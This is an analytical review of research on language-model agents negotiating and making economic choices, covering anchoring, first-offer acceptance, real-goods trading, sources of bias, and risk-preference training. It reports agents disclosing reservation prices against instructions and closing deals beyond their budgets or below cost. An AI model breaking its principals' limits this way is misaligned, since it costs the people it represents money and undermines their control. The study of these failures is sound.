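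An agent's average gain is the share of its negotiations that end in a deal, multiplied by its average gain per deal. A stubborn agent can therefore gain more per deal but less overall, because it closes fewer deals. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models against a simulated opponent that followed fixed rules. The leading models nearly always closed a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much of the bargaining range they won. A firm that tracks only how often its agent reaches agreement would miss this difference.

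### When following an opening offer is a mistake

In human negotiations, the final price tends to follow the opening offer. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) recounts that Galinsky and Mussweiler demonstrated this in 2001. This looks like anchoring, but an opening offer can also carry information that a sensible buyer should use.

Suppose the buyer of the house thinks the seller's limit is equally likely to be 200,000 or 225,000 dollars. Sellers with the higher limit always ask for 240,000. Half of those with the lower limit also ask for 240,000, and the other half ask for 220,000. By Bayes' rule, an asking price of 240,000 raises the probability of the higher limit from one half to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds. The buyer should now expect to pay more, so ignoring the asking price would be a mistake.

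To show a bias, researchers have to change the opening price while keeping the product, both limits and the market information the same. They also need to control the seller's later replies, because a seller who opens high may concede more slowly as well. Finally, the buyer needs to know that the opening price is uninformative, for example because the researchers drew it at random. The experiments on language models meet only some of these conditions.

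### Experiments with opening prices

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, simulated sales of 161 products from online classified advertisements. The buyer and seller were copies of the same model, and each had a target price. In one condition, the researchers told the seller to open above its target. In another, they also warned the buyer about this tactic. They ran 322 negotiations per condition and reported the results on a utility scale, which converts to price rises as a share of the gap between the two targets:

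| Model | Price rise, seller anchors | Price rise, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 38% | 29% |
| Llama 3 70B | 44% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29% | 15% |

The higher opening price can't explain all of the increase in the final price. In one example, an apartment seller opened at 2,550 dollars and settled for 2,150. When instructed to anchor, the seller opened at 2,750 and settled for 2,450. The opening price rose by 200 dollars but the final price rose by 300, because the seller also conceded less. The buyers' instructions included a target price but no reservation price, the price above which they should walk away.

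GPT-4o buyers paid more when the seller anchored with a high opening price, yet they rated the negotiation process slightly higher (5.42 instead of 5.30 out of 7). Takenami and colleagues suggest that a buyer treats a discount from a high opening price as a success. Their apartment example doesn't fit this explanation well, because the buyer got a smaller discount after the higher opening price ($300 instead of $400) and still rated the process higher. Since ratings can rise even when the buyer pays more, a firm shouldn't judge a price by its agent's reported satisfaction.

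The researchers also tested two early reasoning models as buyers. With QwQ, which its developers built from Qwen2.5, the price rise fell from 29 to 18 per cent of the gap, and to zero when QwQ had the warning. OpenAI's o1 was no more resistant to anchoring than GPT-4o without the warning, but with it the rise was 14 per cent instead of 22. Even so, o1 negotiated better than GPT-4o, paying less in every condition, including the one without anchoring. The personality traits the researchers assigned to buyers made no detectable difference.

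Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, changed the opening price of a camera in their benchmark, AgoraBench. They tested three Google models, all of them old by 2026, and also let the buyer open. The average final prices in dollars were:

| Buyer | Seller opens at 550 | Seller opens at 520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 444.60 | 432.10 | 422.60 |
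| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 470.20 | 455.40 | 434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 481.40 | 476.00 | 485.60 |

When the seller opened 30 dollars lower, the final price fell by 5 to 15 dollars, or 18 to 49 per cent of the cut in the opening price. The table gives no measure of spread, so the smallest drop could be due to chance. Making the first offer helped two of the buyers, but Gemini 1.5 Flash paid more when it did so.

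When buyers' opening offers differ, a similar share of the difference remains in the final price. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), buyers using a method called TMI opened 3.74 per cent of the listing price lower than buyers using ordinary reasoning, and their agreed prices were 1.95 per cent of the listing price lower. The method changed how the buyers approached the whole negotiation, so the lower opening may not be the only cause of the lower final prices.

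Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, looked for anchoring in a market instead of a conversation between two agents. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers posted prices that everyone could see, and any agent could trade by accepting the best offer from the other side. The agents' reservation prices ran from 0.75 to 3.25 dollars. The models were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

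The opening offer varied widely from run to run, but the opposing agents' first offers clustered around it. They could have asked for a better price and revised it later, but often didn't. Some clustering was sensible, though, because the opening offer was their first evidence of what other agents would accept.

With GPT-5.4, nearly all of the opposing side's first offers were exactly the agent's own reservation price, where a trade would earn nothing. This looks more like giving up the entire profit at the start than anchoring, because the offer depends on the agent's reservation price and not on the opening price. With GPT-5.4 mini, the pattern was partly reversed, and some agents on the side that moved first offered their own reservation price.

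### Revealed limits and broken budgets

Shah and colleagues ran their house sale negotiation with four small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini). Each model played both buyer and seller 100 times. People in the same negotiation typically settled at 230,000 dollars, the middle of the bargaining range. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini typically settled at 225,000 dollars, the bottom of the range and the best price for the buyer. The typical price was 226,300 dollars for o4-mini and 228,500 dollars for GPT-4.1 nano.

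Shah and colleagues report that all four models, when buying, opened at the seller's lowest acceptable price, which they interpret as a failure to work out how much room there was to bargain. The evidence is doubtful. The buyer prompts printed in the paper, which come from variants of the experiment, give $225,000 as the buyer's target, so a buyer that opened there may have been following instructions. The "opening" figures are also estimates from a curve fitted to all the offers, not actual first offers. By this measure, human buyers started at $230,500 and human sellers at $229,500, which would mean the buyers offered more than the sellers asked.

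The sellers' behaviour is harder to justify, because three of the models often revealed their reservation price early, against their instructions. Once a seller reveals that it will accept 225,000 dollars, the buyer has little reason to offer more.

The models also barely responded to bargaining power. In one variant the seller was in no hurry and had other interested buyers, and in another the seller needed to sell during a recession. In both variants, when the prompt included details of the house, GPT-4o mini typically settled at one end of the range, 225,000 dollars, and GPT-4.1 nano at the other, 235,000 dollars.

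Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found agents that ignored their own limits. They had nine models negotiate over electronics, vehicles and property. The buyer's budget ranged from 20 per cent above the retail price to 20 per cent below the seller's cost, so in some cases the right result was no deal. These are the rates of forbidden deals for five of the models:

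| Model | Buyer exceeded budget | Seller sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The buyers never exceeded a budget at or above the retail price, so the rates at lower budgets were higher than these averages. GPT-4o mini's figure may be low partly because it closed so few deals. GPT-4o judged whether the agents had agreed and at what price, and it may have misjudged a few of these deals.

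A spending limit in the payment software would block an agent that exceeds its budget, but not one that overpays within it. Some buyers with generous budgets paid more than the listed retail price. Often, the seller had asked for the budget, the buyer had revealed it, and the seller had then quoted a price close to it. Buyers with larger budgets also got smaller discounts, by up to nearly 9 percentage points. Part of this gap is automatic, because a buyer with a small budget can only afford the product at a large discount. But a person with plenty of money would rarely pay more than the listed price, so the overpayments are more worrying than the smaller discounts.

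Some buyers also made the odd mistake of reversing their own offers. In one of Oh and colleagues' negotiations, GPT-4o mini offered $480, dropped to $475 and then $450, and finally agreed to $480. Human buyers usually raise their offers as they approach a deal. A seller who sees a buyer do this learns that the lower offers aren't serious.

### Taking the first proposal

An agent can also lose money by not bargaining at all. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) simulates a market where customers' agents search for a restaurant or contractor, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for an order. The researchers told the customers' agents to find the lowest price for an order that met all the customer's requirements.

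All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 was the least extreme. When looking for contractors, it accepted the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent. This 4.5-fold advantage is much smaller than the 10- to 30-fold range in the paper's summary. The leading models showed little preference for businesses at the top of the search results, so a business gained more from replying quickly than from ranking highly.

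Accepting the first proposal does no harm if the later ones are no better. The test of search position used identical businesses, and if the proposals were also equally good, the preference for the first one only shows how the agents broke a tie. Researchers could measure how much extra an agent will pay for the first proposal by raising its price until the agent switches, as Buecheler and colleagues did with product descriptions.

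Bansal and colleagues suspect that the habit of accepting the first proposal helps to explain why customers did worse with more choice. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 44 per cent for GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning). But it fell by only 4 per cent for GPT-4o, which was among the models that most consistently took the first proposal, so the habit alone can't explain the large losses. Which businesses an agent contacts probably matters more, since the first reply from a well-chosen shortlist is likely to be good.

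The study didn't include human shoppers, so it doesn't show whether people would do better. If customers' agents take the first adequate proposal, a business may gain more by replying a second sooner than by lowering its price.

### A market with real goods

Most of these experiments use imaginary products, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in December 2025 in which Claude bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and in what negotiating style. Each person's agent had 100 dollars to spend. The agents then negotiated in the company's messaging system without consulting the employees.

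Anthropic ran the market four times at once. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.5, then its leading model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Only one of the runs with Opus alone was real. Employees made 186 deals in it through their models, worth just over 4,000 dollars, and then exchanged the goods.

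Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. Across all four runs, it sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In the mixed runs, people with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

Opening prices can contribute to such gaps, as in the sale of a lab-grown ruby. Opus asked for 60 dollars, and competing buyers pushed the price up to 65. Haiku asked for 40 and settled for 35. After asking for 40, Haiku could not have got 65 unless buyers had bid against each other, so buyer bias isn't needed to explain this gap.

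Some participants asked their agents to bargain aggressively, and one told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic found no significant benefit from such instructions. Buyers who gave them paid an estimated 56 cents more, with a margin of error of about 4 dollars, so the test could have missed a saving as large as the one from using Opus.

Participants didn't seem to notice when they had the weaker model, Haiku. They rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 their Haiku run, without knowing which model was which. With so few people, that difference could easily be due to chance, but the survey could also have missed a real preference. Still, a loss of a few dollars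 on a second-hand item is hard to notice without seeing what another agent would have got, which is a problem for anyone who relies on people to supervise these agents.

A business can lose much of its profit by using a weaker model to negotiate sales. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, GPT-3.5 sold at prices 14 per cent lower than DeepSeek-R1 did when facing the same strong buyer. If the goods cost 80 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's price, that difference would remove 70 per cent of the profit.

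Training may widen such gaps further. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a negotiation in which the buyer had learned to open very low and concede slowly. The buyer's budget was 56 dollars and the seller's cost was 23.24 dollars. They agreed on 30 dollars, which gave the buyer 79 per cent of the difference between budget and cost.

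### Whether stronger models keep their biases

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, argue that better reasoning does not remove biases from negotiation. Their main evidence comes from games in which a model sold an item to a copy of itself. The seller's cost was between 20 and 40 units of money and the buyer's limit between 60 and 80. They measured both the opening and the final price by their position in the range of possible agreement:

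$$\tilde p=\frac{P-r_s}{r_b-r_s}$$

The two positions had a correlation of 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers read this as strong anchoring, but the sellers chose their own opening prices, and the formula can produce a high correlation without any anchoring. If the seller always opened at 50 and the final price were always 45, the opening couldn't explain any change in the outcome. The correlation would still be above 0.9, because the limits differ from game to game and move both positions up or down together. This concern is realistic because Ríos and colleagues also found that the sellers' openings clustered at round numbers, especially 50.

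The researchers treat the clustering of opening prices as a second bias. A seller that doesn't know the buyer's limit has some reason to open at a similar price whatever its own cost, since the most it can get depends on the buyer. But opening at 50 was a poor choice because every buyer would have paid at least 60, so the seller gave up at least 10 units before the bargaining began.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that stronger models make fewer errors. In its test, a buyer and a seller agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knows how strong demand is. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, grouped into three tiers by strength. The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle tier and zero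 for the strongest. The prompts included the formulas for profit, so avoiding these contracts mainly required calculation.

Other weaknesses have not disappeared as consistently. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) studied negotiations over several terms, where both sides can gain if each gives way on what it values less. The agents worked out early what the other side wanted but didn't reliably ask for anything in return when they offered it. The final agreements reflected the opening offers more than what each side valued. This is more worrying than anchoring on a single price, because both sides can lose from it. Requiring the agents to state a trade before each offer made the offers look more strategic but did not make the agreements more efficient.

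In Struski and colleagues' market, the stronger OpenAI model did worse than the smaller one. GPT-5.4 mini achieved 79 to 91 per cent of the possible gains from trade, which were 7.50 dollars per round, while GPT-5.4 achieved only 36 to 67 per cent. GPT-5.4's agents improved their offers by one cent at a time, and rounds often ended before they traded. A longer time limit might have helped, so the result shows slow bargaining more than an inability to reach good prices. This slow bargaining is the opposite of the early acceptance in *Magentic Marketplace*, so it is hard to attribute both to one bias that all models share.

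The evidence therefore supports only part of Ríos et al.'s claim. Stronger models have nearly stopped breaking limits they can check by arithmetic, but they don't all bargain well. It is uncertain whether they are still easy to anchor on price. Takenami et al. and Oh et al., who deliberately varied the opening price, tested no models from 2026. The studies of newer models mostly observed opening prices that the agents chose themselves.

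Ríos and colleagues are more convincing when they point out that models don't converge on one way of bargaining. In Liang and Xu's tests, when two copies of the same model negotiated, the buyer won 40 per cent of the gains on average with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen. These differences matter to whoever pays for the agent, but they don't prove a bias, since any split within the range leaves both sides better off. When Qwen's strongest model sold to the other companies' strongest models, it kept only 27 per cent of the gains, although models of its tier never accepted a losing contract.

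## Why models show these biases, and what reduces them

A firm that finds a bias in its agent needs to know the cause, because different causes call for different remedies. If a model orders badly because it lacks the right formula, a better prompt will help. If the habit comes from training, the firm may need further training or limits outside the model. Researchers have proposed four main explanations, and each makes a prediction that experiments can check:

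| Explanation | How the bias would arise | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | The model reproduces how people write about decisions | Models that learned from the same text share biases, even after different later training |
| Human feedback | Raters reward answers that sound human or careful | The bias appears or grows during feedback training |
| Missing calculation | The model answers without working out a result that it could have worked out | The bias shrinks when the model writes out its steps first |
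| Network design | The network gives too much weight to some numbers in the prompt, such as the earliest or latest | Models with the same design share the bias, whatever their training |

More than one of these can be true, and different biases may have different causes.

### Swapping the training data

Pretraining is the text-prediction stage, and fine-tuning is later training on a much smaller set of examples. The developers of two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, had fine-tuned them on different collections of instructions and answers. To separate the effects of the two stages, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned each model on both collections. They trained each combination three times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples.

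They then measured 32 biases in every resulting model. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked what percentage the model would allocate to some purpose. In a second version of the question, they first asked whether it would allocate more than 74 per cent. The difference between the answers gives a score from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model's bias runs in the same direction as people's.

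Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. The researchers grouped the models each way and scored how separate the groups were, from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for perfect separation. Grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014. Even 0.104 is low. On average, two models with the same pretraining were only 11 per cent closer to each other than two models with different pretraining.

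Chance accounts for some of the remaining variation. The same bias could be close to zero with some random seeds and much larger with others. Even when averaged over three seeds, the bias scores correlated with those of the developers' own fine-tuned versions at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. So a firm that fine-tunes the same model twice on the same data should test both versions.

Fine-tuning also seems to bring out biases such as belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. Before fine-tuning, OLMo and T5 both scored near zero for belief bias on valid arguments. After their developers' fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning data, most models were still biased in the same direction as their original family. They conclude that pretraining creates a hidden tendency and fine-tuning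 reveals it.

The experiment doesn't show that human text causes the tendency. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and network design, and nobody varied the pretraining text while keeping the rest the same. The researchers found the same grouping in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which have much more similar designs, so design is probably not the whole explanation. In the main experiment, they also fine-tuned the models on example answers instead of human ratings, so it provides little evidence about the effect of feedback.

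### Feedback, ethics and caution

Bini and colleagues suspect that human feedback made newer models' preferences more human-like, but they can't test this with their data because all twelve of their models, including the older ones, were trained with human feedback. OpenAI's later models have also become less human-like in their preferences, moving from clear risk aversion in GPT-4.1 to near neutrality in GPT-5.6.

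*How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024) also tested whether training a model to behave ethically makes it cautious. The researchers started with a version of Mistral 7B that had little such training. They fine-tuned it on small sets of example answers, drawn from about 60 each for harmless, helpful and honest behaviour, first separately and then together. Then they offered each version 10 dollars and let it bet any part of the money, with an even chance of doubling or losing the amount it bet.

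The original model staked 6.98 dollars on average. Training on the harmless or helpful examples alone lowered this to about 5 dollars, and training on all three sets lowered it to 1.82. When asked directly, the model trained on all three sets called itself risk-averse about 98 per cent of the time. It still staked the least when the researchers told every version to be risk-loving.

This shows a change in attitude but not an average financial loss, because each dollar staked returns either two dollars or nothing, so the average result is the same whatever the stake. A second test, in which the models divided money between a stock index fund and government bonds, is better evidence of a loss. When given average returns from outside recessions, the original model put 54 per cent in stocks and the fully trained one put in 35 per cent. When given returns from recessions, they put in 43 and 4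 per cent, but stocks usually do badly in recessions, so the more cautious choice may have been the better one.

The researchers also report that too much ethical training ruins forecasts. The models read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and rated planned capital spending from −1 (a large cut) to 1 (a large increase). The average rating fell from 0.124 for the original model to 0.001 for the fully trained one. But a zero could mean either "no change" or "no information is provided", so a model that declined to judge would get the same score as one that expected no change. Training on just one of the three qualities improved the forecasts.

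Each of these Mistral results comes from a single fine-tuned model. The random seed mattered a lot in Itzhak and colleagues' experiment, so asking one model 100 times can't show how a second fine-tuned model would answer. A later version of the work, *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), covers 50 models and reports that a 10 per cent higher ethics score goes with 2 to 8 per cent less appetite for risk. This makes chance a less likely explanation, though models that score higher on ethics may differ in other ways.

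Olmo 3, a family of open models with published versions from each stage of training, provides more direct evidence about feedback. Ge and colleagues gave their gambles to versions saved before and after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the same kind of signal that human raters provide. For the conversational 7B model, the estimated value exponent was 0.88 both before and after, and the probability weighting changed only from 0.80 to 0.81. The test used just three pairs of gambles, so it could have missed a moderate increase in caution, but the results don't support the idea that feedback is the main source of human-like choices.

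### Whether the model calculates

Ge and colleagues also compared open models trained for mathematical reasoning with conversational models from the same families. They estimated how consistently each model picks the option it values more. On their scale, 0.01 means almost random choice and 1,000 means almost perfect consistency, and these are also the limits they set for the estimates:

| Model | Gains, stated odds | Losses, stated odds | Gains, past payoffs | Losses, past payoffs |
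|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, conversational | 57 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematical | 1,000 | 403 | 7 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B, conversational | 56 | 0.01 | 17 | 2.84 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 726 | 1,000 | 668 | 585 |
| Olmo-3-7B, conversational | 215 | 121 | 4.80 | 1.29 |
| Olmo-3-7B, reasoning | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 466 |

When the prompt stated the odds, every reasoning or mathematical model was far more consistent than its conversational counterpart and chose almost as a payoff maximizer would. Two of the conversational models chose almost at random between losses. When the models saw only past payoffs, the small mathematical model lost most of its consistency. This fits the calculation hypothesis, because the model could no longer just multiply numbers from the prompt and had to estimate the odds first.

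The training history of the Olmo models suggests that being able to calculate isn't enough to make a model's choices consistent. The conversational 7B model began as an early version of the reasoning model, but after further training on conversational answers it was less consistent than the model it came from. Ge and colleagues suggest that this training on example answers, which comes before preference training, is the main source of the difference between conversational and reasoning models. If so, fine-tuning can matter more than Itzhak and colleagues' experiment suggests. Their experiment may have understated its effect because the two datasets they swapped both taught models to follow instructions and neither was designed to teach long reasoning.

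Reasoning training doesn't always produce orderly choices. Wang, Li and Chen found that the small reasoning model was the least predictable of the six models they tested. They also report that reasoning models often got stuck while reasoning and never gave a final answer. Ordinary instruction training made choices more orderly. The share of choices that the best utility function could predict rose from 70 to 94 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 75 to 83 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B.

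Mikaelson and colleagues tested the calculation hypothesis by changing how they asked the question. They gave their 20-token gamble to 15 OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. The older models were closer to risk-neutral when they wrote out their reasoning before answering, and also when they saw all eleven sure amounts together instead of one at a time. The researchers argue that both conditions make it easier to calculate the expected value and compare it with the sure amount.

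The result for showing the amounts together may have a simpler explanation. The list ran from 5 to 15 tokens, so its midpoint was 10, also the gamble's expected value. A model that always switched halfway down a list would look risk-neutral without calculating anything. A list from 2 to 12 tokens, with a midpoint of 7, would help to distinguish switching halfway from calculating. The result for written reasoning doesn't depend on the list in this way, so it is better evidence of calculation.

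Poor calculation can't explain everything, however. Claude Opus 5, a leading model of 2026, was more risk-averse than the other leading models and more sensitive to the details of each case. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are both more able and more inclined to choose by expected value, and better arithmetic can't explain the inclination. Four leading models also became more cautious as the stakes rose from 10 dollars to 10 million. A failure to calculate can't easily explain this, since the arithmetic is the same apart from the extra zeros. The researchers suggest that the models may be copying people's caution about large sums, or that training for safe behaviour may have caused it. Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick also learned from human text but didn't become more cautious, so the text alone is probably not the reason.

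### Whether the network's design is to blame

Ordering errors persisted when the prompt included the formula, and Liu and colleagues attribute them to "architectural constraints", meaning the network's design. They propose that the mechanism is attention, the part of the network that controls how much each earlier piece of text influences the next. Attention might keep a model's order close to a number it has already read, much as anchoring does in people.

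The conclusion doesn't follow, because supplying a formula rules out only the possibility that the model lacked it. A model that has the formula can still use the wrong cost, make an arithmetic error or lower the answer because of caution learned in training. GPT-4o also ordered almost perfectly in one experiment that supplied the formula, which it couldn't have done if the design common to such models prevented correct orders. GPT-4 and GPT-4o may differ in design, but OpenAI hasn't published the details, and Liu and colleagues didn't test any such difference.

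A proper test would vary the model's design while keeping the training the same, or at least move the average demand to different places in the prompt to see whether the order quantity changes. Some models are sensitive to position. GPT-4o, for example, favoured the first of two products. But in Ge and colleagues' tests, changing the order of the options affected conversational models much more than reasoning models, and this was also generally true among the open models. The two Olmo 7B models have the same underlying network, so training must account for the difference between them. Training can apparently remove most of a position effect, even if the design makes one possible.

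### Instructions and lessons

Some remedies target a single task. Prompting one model to reflect improved its newsvendor orders, and spending caps and reinforcement learning cut costs in the supply-chain games. A firm can also use a standard ordering rule for the arithmetic. Bini and colleagues tested three broader instructions on models from 2022 to 2024.

The simplest method was to tell the model to think of itself as "a rational investor" who uses expected utility. Across all twelve models, this raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions, though the second gain is only weakly significant. These gains are small given that, without the prompt, more than half of the answers to many preference questions were human-like. Telling the models to act as ordinary retail investors lowered the share of rational answers to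 preference questions by 3.9 points. This fits the explanation that the biases come from human text, since a role can make a model imitate one kind of writer more than another.

The researchers suggest that the rational-investor role works partly by encouraging analysis. The role raised the share of answers that the models labelled as analytical by 11.4 percentage points, and those answers were about 40 points more likely to be rational. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 4.6 points, close to the total effect. But the answer template put the choice before the explanation and label. Models write in order, so they had already chosen when they labelled their answers, and the labels can't show that analysis caused the choices.

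The second instruction combined the same role with a four-step procedure:

1. List every possible level of final wealth.
2. Calculate the utility of each.
3. Multiply each utility by its probability.
4. Add up the results and choose the option with the highest total.

This procedure had no effect on three questions about prospect theory, which seems to contradict the calculation hypothesis. However, if the researchers kept the same answer template, the model had to state its choice before writing any of the steps. A firm can avoid this problem by asking for the calculation before the decision.

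The third instruction backfired. It added a summary of prospect theory, written by GPT-4o, and told the model to avoid the mistakes described. On the same three questions, rational answers fell by about 29 points and human-like answers rose by about 20. Bini and colleagues blame information overload, but the four-step procedure was also long and did no harm. More likely, the models followed the summary's detailed description of how people choose, despite the warning at the end. Newer models may handle the warning better, but a firm should test any lesson about biases before adding it to its agent's prompt.

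### Training a model to a chosen attitude to risk

Wang, Li and Chen tried to give six small open models a specific attitude to risk. They chose a target utility function, used it to pick the better option in many pairs of lotteries, and then tried to make the models choose the same way. They suggest that in practice the target would come from a survey of the person or company that will use the model.

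Showing a model up to 40 example choices in the prompt didn't help. General instructions to be bold or cautious did change its answers to a standard questionnaire on risk tolerance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score rose from 26 to 42 with bold instructions and fell to 15 with cautious ones. Such instructions can move a model in the right direction, but they don't specify how much expected profit it should give up for certainty. The model's questionnaire answers may also be a poor guide to how it will act.

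Training worked better. In one method, the model simply learned to predict the target's choices. In the other, called direct preference optimization, it learned to favour the target's choice $y$ over the rejected option $\bar y$ by minimizing

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}-\log\frac{p(\bar y)}{p_0(\bar y)}\right]\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model now gives to an answer, $p_0$ is the probability it gave before training, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The expression gets smaller as the model raises the probability of the target's choice and lowers that of the other option. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

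The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct agreed with four of the six targets on new lotteries. The last column is the best achievable result, which is below 100 per cent because the targets' choices included some randomness:

| Target | Learning to predict choices | Preference training | Best achievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately cautious (logarithmic utility) | 83.4% | 92.2% | 94.3% |
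| Strongly cautious | 68.0% | 90.9% | 98.6% |
| Risk-seeking | 92.3% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| Prospect theory | 85.2% | 92.6% | 94.7% |

Preference training reached 84.6 to 98.3 per cent across all six models and targets. The last target used the 1992 parameters, including a loss aversion of 2.25, so the method can also train a human bias into a model.

High agreement doesn't guarantee that the model has learned the intended attitude to risk, because choosers with different attitudes often agree. In one of the paper's example questions, option A gives an even chance of 100 or 200 dollars, and option B gives a 60 per cent chance of 120 dollars and a 40 per cent chance of 140. A risk-neutral chooser values A at 150 dollars and B at 128. A chooser with logarithmic utility and no other wealth values them at about 141 and 128. Both choose A, so this question can't distinguish them. A firm should test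 mainly on questions where its own attitude to risk leads to a different choice from maximizing expected value.

The trained attitude also carried over only partly to other tasks. With four options instead of two, agreement fell to between 71 and 94 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. On a questionnaire covering five kinds of risk, training on lotteries changed answers about money much more than answers about health, ethics and social life. A purchasing agent trained this way might therefore be careful enough about prices but still take too many risks with product safety. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) also found that preference training helped models match the attitudes of particular people, mainly in how they weighed losses.

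### When a correction goes too far

A model that maximizes accurately can do more damage than a biased one if the prompt names the wrong goal. In the newsvendor problem with a price of 12 francs and a cost of 9, if the prompt asks for the highest expected revenue instead of profit, a perfect maximizer orders 300 units, because revenue never falls when the order rises. It sells 150.5 units on average, takes in 1,806 francs and pays 2,700, for an average loss of 894 francs. GPT-4's biased average order would have lost only 85 francs.

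Mikaelson and colleagues found signs of this rigidity in GPT-5.6 Sol. In some of their token gambles, the final number of tokens also determined how much computing power an AI system would receive, how strongly the researchers would steer it towards helpful behaviour, or how much money a person would get. Eight of nine models changed their choices in response to at least one of these consequences, nearly always becoming more cautious, but GPT-5.6 Sol didn't respond to any. A firm may want this for routine orders, but it is a poor sign for decisions in which the same number can have very different consequences.

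The models chose more consistently when a case stated a definite consequence, such as the seizure of a bank. In three of these cases, small changes to the prompt moved the certainty equivalent (CE) by only 1 to 6 per cent of the range between the worst and best outcomes. In three cases where the bad outcome was just a lower quantity, such as less revenue, the CE moved by 15 to 24 per cent. The models departed from expected value just as much in both sets of cases, so stating the consequence made them more consistent but no more risk-neutral. A firm that must keep at least 50,000 dollars in cash should therefore put that figure in the prompt, along with what happens if the balance drops below it.

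## What human reviewers add, and where they fail

A firm can put a cash limit in the prompt only if someone remembers the limit, so many firms will also want a person to check the agent's decisions. In INFORMS's announcement of Chen and colleagues' study of 18 biases, team member Meena Andiappan says that AI should be "treated like an employee who makes important decisions", with oversight and ethical guidelines. The team recommends regular audits of those decisions. Tracy Jenkin, another member, tells managers to test models on their own tasks and to repeat the tests regularly.

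A supervisor often notices an employee's mistake because the supervisor would have decided differently. But if a model learned a bias from people, the person who checks its work may have the same bias.

### When the reviewer shares the bias

Suppose a manager reviews GPT-4's orders in the standard newsvendor problem. For the high-margin good, the model proposes 182 units, its average order in Liu and colleagues' experiment. A manager who thinks like Schweitzer and Cachon's students would have ordered 177, so 182 looks fine. But the best order is 225, and approving 182 costs about 37 francs of expected profit every season.

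For the low-margin good, the model proposes 175 units and the manager would have ordered 134, so this time the manager objects. If the manager compromises on the midpoint, about 155 units, the order still loses money on average. Without the model, the manager would have made a small profit.

Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. Suppose the model and the manager each get one order in five badly wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only one order in 25. If they make the same errors, both are wrong on one in five, and the manager catches none of the model's errors.

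Agreement between a person and a model can mislead even when neither is biased. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses the case where both have seen some of the same evidence. For example, the warning in the onion newsletter from the first section puts the probability of a shortage at about 31 per cent. A model that has read the same newsletter will also warn of a shortage, which adds no new information, but a buyer who treats this as a second, independent warning will raise their estimate to 64 per cent. In the paper's analysis, this double-counting can make it better to withhold a weak model's advice, but a strong enough model is still worth consulting.

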